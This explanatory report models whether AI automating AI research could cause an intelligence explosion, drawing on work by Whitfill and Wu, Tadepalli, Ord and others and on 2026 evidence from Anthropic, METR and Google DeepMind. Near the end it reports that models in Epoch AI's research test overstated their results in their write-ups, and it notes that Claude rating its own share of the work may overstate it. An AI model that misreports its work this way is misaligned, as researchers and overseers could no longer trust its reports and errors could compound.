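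They then measured compute by the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of chips fell. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something as it gets more expensive can't easily do without it. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without adding experiments, and vice versa.

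In that case, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible. The answer therefore depends on how they count compute, and they didn't claim to know which way is right.

Neither estimate is a good reason to be confident about σ, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute the companies used for research. A news report put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, so they assumed the same fraction for every company in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because the number of large experiments is research compute divided by training compute. They had in effect assumed that one of the two inputs they were studying never changed, and they acknowledged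 that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The estimate of 2.58 uses better data but ignores the possibility that larger systems need larger experiments.

### Efficiency and capability

The models so far treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli, an economist at the policy research organisation GovAI, objects that this assumption makes any researcher replaceable by enough weaker ones. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

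Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it has already taken over. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency in this model, though in everyday usage it would often be called capability.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same chips across all of them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. The slower of the two improvements therefore limits overall progress, and an explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1.

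Earlier models started from the point when AI could do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. This condition is useful because researchers can already observe how quickly AI is taking over tasks.

Tadepalli combined four estimates to get an efficiency improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07.

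Measuring capability was harder because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is how long a task takes a person when an AI can complete it in half of its attempts. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Software progress alone would then cut the human share by roughly two thirds a year, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

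That figure is based on the assumption that longer tasks are always harder for AI. But choosing a promising research direction might take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. METR's tasks are also not a representative sample of AI research, so the apparent safety margin may be misleading.

To allow for errors, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56 per cent of the runs, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion, because the ranges he drew from are rough summaries of weak evidence.

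The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model would. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Three of the four estimates he combined for that rate are between about 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, but the fourth, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, is about 9 per cent a year. If the fourth were right, efficiency returns would be only about 0.1.

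Tadepalli's model improves the description of research labour but leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. His 49 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption that the shortage of compute Whitfill and Wu studied doesn't stop progress. He also treats AI that is far better than people at choosing what to study only as a gain in efficiency, though such AI might make an explosion more likely.

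### Feedback through hardware

The shortage of compute matters less if AI also helps produce more of it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Research can also enlarge the economy, which can then pay for more research.

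Feedback loops that are too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for adding them up. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in software speeds up software discovery by 8 per cent through better AI researchers. The software's growth rate then falls, because discovery has sped up by less than the software has improved. If the same improvement also led to better chips that sped up discovery by another 3 per cent, the total would be 11 per cent and growth would accelerate.

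In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation elsewhere advances fast enough. This counters the claim that any remaining human task must stop an explosion, but nobody yet knows whether automation will advance that fast.

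Hardware research has historically had strong returns. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about five times for each doubling of total research spending on graphics chips, though they think it may be too high. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more factories relieves the shortage of chips directly, whereas improving software can only make better use of existing chips. The hardware loops are also much slower, so they make an explosion over years more plausible than one over months.

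None of these results implies that an explosion has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that each point had added 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. They thought the effect had been growing, so the loop could pass the threshold soon. Progress could also accelerate mainly in the narrow skills that help with AI research, with much smaller gains in other work.

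### Experiments that would measure r and σ

Better records from AI companies would be the easiest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Yearly figures for research compute would replace the fraction that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. But even with these records, economists couldn't fully separate the effects of researchers and chips, because companies usually increase both at the same time.

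An experiment could distinguish between high and low values of σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. AI agents make it easier to vary labour too. A company could give groups of one, ten and a hundred agents the same chips for the same number of weeks, then repeat the test with more chips. If compute and labour have equal weight, a hundred agents should supply about 30 times as much research effort as one if σ is 2, but only twice as much if σ is 0.5.

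To measure r, the company would have to keep the chips fixed for longer and let the agents build on their own discoveries. If total research effort doubles and the software becomes more than twice as efficient, r is above 1 over that range. The company would need to measure the agents' useful work as well as their number, since a hundred copies of one model may repeat the same idea.

All the improvements would then have to pass a test at full scale. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and this possibility accounts for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Ho and Whitfill point out that such a test needs enough compute for a leading training run, which only a few companies have. Testing the same methods at several smaller sizes would take less compute and could show whether their advantage grows or shrinks with size. If the ranking of methods stays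 the same as the models grow, AI researchers could learn a great deal from small experiments, but if it keeps changing, extra researchers will soon have to wait for chips to run large ones.

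## Toby Ord, 2026: how short must each cycle of improvement become?

When r is above 1, the economists' equation gives an infinite rate of progress on a definite date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in August 2026 that a real feedback loop is much less likely to behave like this than the equation implies. The equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI has to exist before it can build its successor, and building one takes time.

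### Why the equation reaches infinity

If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, *A*. The equation then simplifies to

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

The constant k sets the initial pace. Ord writes the exponent p as r. This exponent is a different number from the returns to research effort, but both are above 1 in the same cases.

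If p is 0, growth is linear, and if p is 1, it is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes 1/2^(p − 1) times as long as the one before. That is half as long when p is 2, and 99.3 per cent as long when p is 1.01. In the second case, nobody would notice the difference from exponential growth at first, but infinitely many doublings would still take a finite time, about 145 years if the first took one year.

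Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the practical question is how large *A* grows before the equation stops describing the world.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A.

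Here the growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never reaches infinity in a finite time. The solution is a double exponential, A(t) = A₀^(e^t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If *A* starts at 2 and the exponent doubles every year, *A* is 4 after one year, then 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, 4.3 billion. After ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite. The first four doublings of *A* take about 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit.

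Ord's general test adds up the time the whole climb would take. If *A* rises at a speed of f(A), a small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time from the starting value A₀ to infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

*A* reaches infinity at time t* if this integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, or *A* stops growing. For f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is exactly 1. For f(A) = A log A, it grows like log(log A), extremely slowly but without limit.

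Such a formula could describe AI research if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil preferred this version in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". But Ord concedes that the formula covers only a narrow range of cases, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicated each other's work a little or ideas became slightly harder to find. The example shows that the economists' conclusion depends on their choice of formula, but it gives little reason to expect a different outcome.

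### One AI has to be finished before the next

Ord's stronger argument is about how long each trip round the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the growth well enough. In AI development, each step can last months or years.

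The table compares two loops that start with *A* at 1. In the first, every cycle takes three months and each AI adds A² to *A*, so the gains are enormous. In the second, each AI adds only 1, but each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

| Cycles finished | Fixed cycle: month | Fixed cycle: *A* | Halving cycle: month | Halving cycle: *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
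| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,806 | 5.63 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.3 million | 5.81 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | a 209-digit number | 5.99 | 11 |
| Infinitely many | never | – | 6 | infinite |

Fixed three-month cycles never produce a singularity, because only finitely many fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A smooth equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A² per cycle, would reach infinity after three months, when the first new AI is only just ready. In the halving loop, infinitely many cycles finish within six months, so *A* passes every finite number even though it rises by only 1 per cycle.

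Ord proves that such a loop produces a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* grows without limit. Cycles can shrink towards zero and still add up to an infinite total. If they take 3 months, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on, with the *n*th taking 3/*n* months, a hundred cycles take about 16 months and a million take about 43, but the total has no limit. Larger gains per cycle can't produce a singularity if the total time is infinite. Solomonoff's thought experiment meets both conditions, because each doubling of computing speed halves the next cycle.

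The theorem is about infinity, however, and the loop with the singularity is less impressive than the fixed loop at any speed engineers could achieve. To get from 41 to 42, it needs a cycle of about seven millionths of a second. The fixed loop reaches 42 in nine months with no cycle shorter than three months, but it is unrealistic in another way, since its fifth AI has to be 1,800 times better than its fourth.

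The fixed loop also shows that falling doubling times are not a sign of a singularity. *A* doubles once in the first three-month cycle and about every eight days on average in the fifth, even though the generation time stays the same. With r = 1.39, the ninth doubling in the economists' equation takes half a month. If each AI still took three months to build, each new one would have to be 64 times better than its predecessor to keep up that pace. Bostrom's curve would require even larger improvements, because the doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes only 19 hours. Such figures are believable only if the cycles become much shorter or single generations bring huge improvements.

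### What keeps the cycles long

Different ways of improving AI have very different generation times. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months to develop a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds to develop a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work). An AI could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

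Pretraining is therefore the most important limit on a software intelligence explosion. In March 2025, training a leading system took about three months, and companies released new ones only every year or two. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much retraining would slow the cycle of improvement. If a company's training methods become twice as efficient, it can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. Seven halvings would cut a 90-day run to 17 hours, but they would use up a 128-fold gain in efficiency that could have gone into better models.

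Forethought's central estimate, which it calls very uncertain, is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This corresponds to p = 1.2. If training has to speed up as well, software must double a sixth time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows an explosion proportionally more if it would otherwise be faster. In an extreme case where one software doubling would be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

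That calculation assumes training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI can do all the research but training still takes months. In most rows of the table below, software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of 2025. In the last row, it doubles every two weeks.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months to infinity, no retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
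|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day training run makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. Forethought concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already become shorter or AI could improve a great deal without retraining. These delays are large for anyone planning a response, but they don't stop the acceleration. The model still reaches infinity because it retrains the AI continuously and sets no minimum time for a generation. Ord accepts that developers could shorten training considerably but expects them to reach a minimum length.

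Companies can avoid some retraining. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes less time than training a new one, and better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect almost at once. Researchers can also keep improving the software while the next model trains. Forethought thinks such improvements could allow a very fast takeoff. Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply to many of these improvements, but neither Ord nor Forethought measured how much an AI could improve without a new model.

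People can also lengthen a cycle on purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month training run, but such a delay sets progress back by less than six weeks if research on better methods continues.

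### Fast growth with a minimum cycle

Suppose that generation times can fall but never go below some minimum, and that each generation improves *A* by the same percentage. Ord expects such an explosion to have four phases:

1. *A* grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again but at a much higher rate.
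4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase could be extremely fast even without a singularity. Suppose every generation doubles *A*, and the first cycle takes 3 months, the second 1.5 months and each later one the minimum of 1 month. *A* then grows 512-fold in the first year and 4,096-fold a year after that, for as long as the gains last. A loop with a fixed three-month cycle, which also has no singularity, would increase *A* only 16-fold a year.

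The ceiling might be far below the best possible intelligence. Ord points out that even a perfect neural network could be much worse than some unknown kind of algorithm, and that training data lacks a lot of information about many fields. An explosion could therefore stop at a level that depends on the methods and data its developers happened to start with.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model. He defines a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

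R = χ × a / σ.

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones later. More chips and researchers speed this up, but the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to become a better research tool. At that limit, the effect of an improvement is multiplied by R once per cycle. If R is 2 and τ is six months, the effect doubles every six months, however much the company spends.

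Burtsev's simulations show that a fixed delay can rule out a singularity without making the transition to superintelligence slow. With τ fixed at six months, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years if there is no feedback from AI to research, but just over five months with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose the strength of the feedback and the two thresholds as illustrations, so these figures are not forecasts.

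How much Ord's argument matters therefore depends on what "intelligence explosion" means. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call progress that keeps speeding up without more human labour or training compute "self-sustaining acceleration". Ord gives a good reason to think an intelligence explosion in this sense is unlikely, but self-sustaining acceleration remains possible as long as the cycles are getting shorter or the gains per cycle are growing. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, could be dangerous.

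Ord is more sceptical than his theorem requires. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. The theorem supports neither judgement, because it doesn't give the minimum generation time, the gain per generation or the date when the loop begins.

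### What measurements can and cannot reveal

Ord's results also imply that an experiment measuring r over a few doublings cannot settle whether a curve reaches infinity, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. He gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the capability would be about 310 times its original level after a year but would never become infinite. Ord would still count a measured value of r above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and a value below it as some evidence against.

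Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes one mistake in every 100 on average. At 99.99 per cent it makes one in 10,000, and at 100 per cent the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. Ord writes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but that the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

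He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. These figures would be more useful than another capability score for judging how close a loop is to its minimum cycle. If scores rise faster while generation times stay the same, each generation is bringing larger gains. If generation times are also falling, the companies still have room to speed up the loop.

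## Inside AI companies, 2026: is AI progress speeding up?

Ord wanted AI companies to report how long they take to build each generation of AI. In 2026, they mostly reported how much of that work they now leave to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the most, and in the autumn it let the evaluator METR examine its internal data.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of no growth.

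Anthropic also tried to measure AI's part in its research and development as a whole. It used a scale from Epoch AI on which level 0 means no AI and level 5 means AI working entirely alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Chan and colleagues report that level 4 work rose from 1 per cent of the total in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and that no work reached level 5.

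The ratings came from Claude itself. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. A model that judges its own contribution may overstate it. In over 90 per cent of the work, AI was already collaborating with people or doing even more, so a small change in where Claude drew the line could move many tasks into level 4. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

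In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Citing OpenAI's September report on research acceleration, he writes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among the company's researchers were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. This shows how useful the researchers think the agents are, but not how much they discovered with them, and seven times the spending could easily bring much less than seven times the results.

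### Why more code need not mean faster progress

None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have spent that long on them.

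Writing code is also only part of AI research. Suppose it used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get less than 1.7 times as much done, because they would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human review has become a new bottleneck because its engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

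Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. METR (2026) later found signs that newer tools do speed programmers up, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the trials unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and thought the staff survey in that report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

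### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure the models. METR staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

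METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

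Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR saw two possible reasons for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling would not be real, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

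Claude also gets close to full marks on more and more of the tests, so those tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Two weeks after the assessment, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Even an accurate score on tasks with clear answers is weak evidence of how well a model does messier work.

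METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

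Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than they should need to. One reason to trust it is that it contradicted Anthropic, its host. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that document. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently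 meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for this estimate. If progress is now 1.9 times its old pace, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025.

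Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the answer well above a factor of two. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs, and researchers speed up only the software. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double.

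The second step accounts for experiments. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra assumes software progress is two to three times faster, which would take four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to very roughly ten times to account for the discoveries that the faster pace has already used up. This means researchers working ten times as fast, which would help a company more than a tenfold increase in staff. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

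This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers have overestimated such gains before. And Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

Tadepalli doubts that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't exclude this, because experiments use a separate share of the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

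labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, software progress becomes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for 46 per cent of the speed-up and the extra compute accounts for the rest. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

One could argue that AI still caused the whole increase if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful. That is a fair way to assign credit for the past year, but it doesn't support the idea of a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without new chips.

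### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and investment in its organisation.

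Koray Kavukcuoglu later seemed to say the opposite. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports an interview published on 29 November in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements may be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace, and AI would be a major cause of progress even though progress wasn't speeding up. Google's AI may also have become more useful during those weeks. If the statements do conflict, the October report is better evidence because it relied on a measured trend, while the interview relied only on an executive's impression. The report also shows that a company can have AI do most of its coding without its models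 improving any faster.

### A jump, a faster rate or an acceleration

A year with twice the usual progress could have several explanations. AI might have caused a single jump, after which the old pace returned. It might have raised the pace to a new, steady level. Or the pace might still be rising, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The table shows each possibility on an index that used to gain 10 points a year.

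| Months | One-off jump | Steady faster rate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 115 | 110 | 108 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | 125 | 130 | 138 |
| 24 | 130 | 140 | 165 |

All three columns gain 20 points in the first year, twice the old rate, so the headline figure fits all three. Models from the months in between can help tell them apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that the public models alone could support the first column, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and roughly the old pace otherwise. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. These scores continued the faster climb and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

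The published data therefore fit a faster rate better than a single jump, at least at Anthropic and for about a year. They can't show whether the rate itself rose during that year, because the figure of 1.9 is an average with a wide margin of error. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast, and Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

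Cotra points out that even holding progress at a steady doubled pace requires more and more help. Researchers who work through the easy discoveries twice as fast reach the hard ones sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so something else has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra expects it to be AI's contribution, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Tadepalli's account, it could equally be the supply of research compute.

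The third column would show a self-sustaining acceleration only if the pace kept rising without more human labour or training compute, and Anthropic has been adding both. So nobody has yet observed such an acceleration at any company. The evidence from Anthropic is what we would expect whether an acceleration is about to begin or will never happen.

### Experiments on open-ended research

Whether AI's contribution can keep growing depends largely on the work that people still do, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that this work is mainly choosing what to try. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the goal in this test is set in advance, and the model can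 check every idea by timing the code.

In a harder test, agents designed their own experiments. The goal was to close the gap between a strong model supervised by a weaker one and the same model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

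Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model's suggestion won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The results show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than people.

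Two outside experiments gave less favourable results for AI. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

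In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

Three research problems are a very small sample, and the models in Epoch AI's test were no longer the newest. Two newer models did better, but they still didn't fully solve the task, and the human method was already in their training data. Such experiments will continue to have this problem because published ideas end up in the training data of later models. The exaggerated write-ups may matter more than the low scores. If agents build on one another's results without a person checking them, errors can accumulate as fast as discoveries, which would seriously weaken a feedback loop even if the agents were very capable.

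### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

Naam saw no sign of acceleration in his data, which include scores on the Epoch index, METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and OpenAI's figures from its own research. In his model, progress gets harder as it goes on, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. Part of AI's contribution therefore only offsets the rising difficulty.

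Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had also concluded that the loop was too weak, but by a much smaller margin. They put the gain at 9 per cent per index point and the threshold at 15 per cent, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach it. Their threshold amounts to assuming that each point makes the next about 15 per cent harder to gain.

Naam may define the strength of the loop slightly differently, but applying his multiples to the same threshold gives an idea of the difference. The last column of the table shows how fast progress would be after ten more points if the company added no people or chips.

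| Estimate | Productivity gain per point | Pace after ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15% | 100% of today's |
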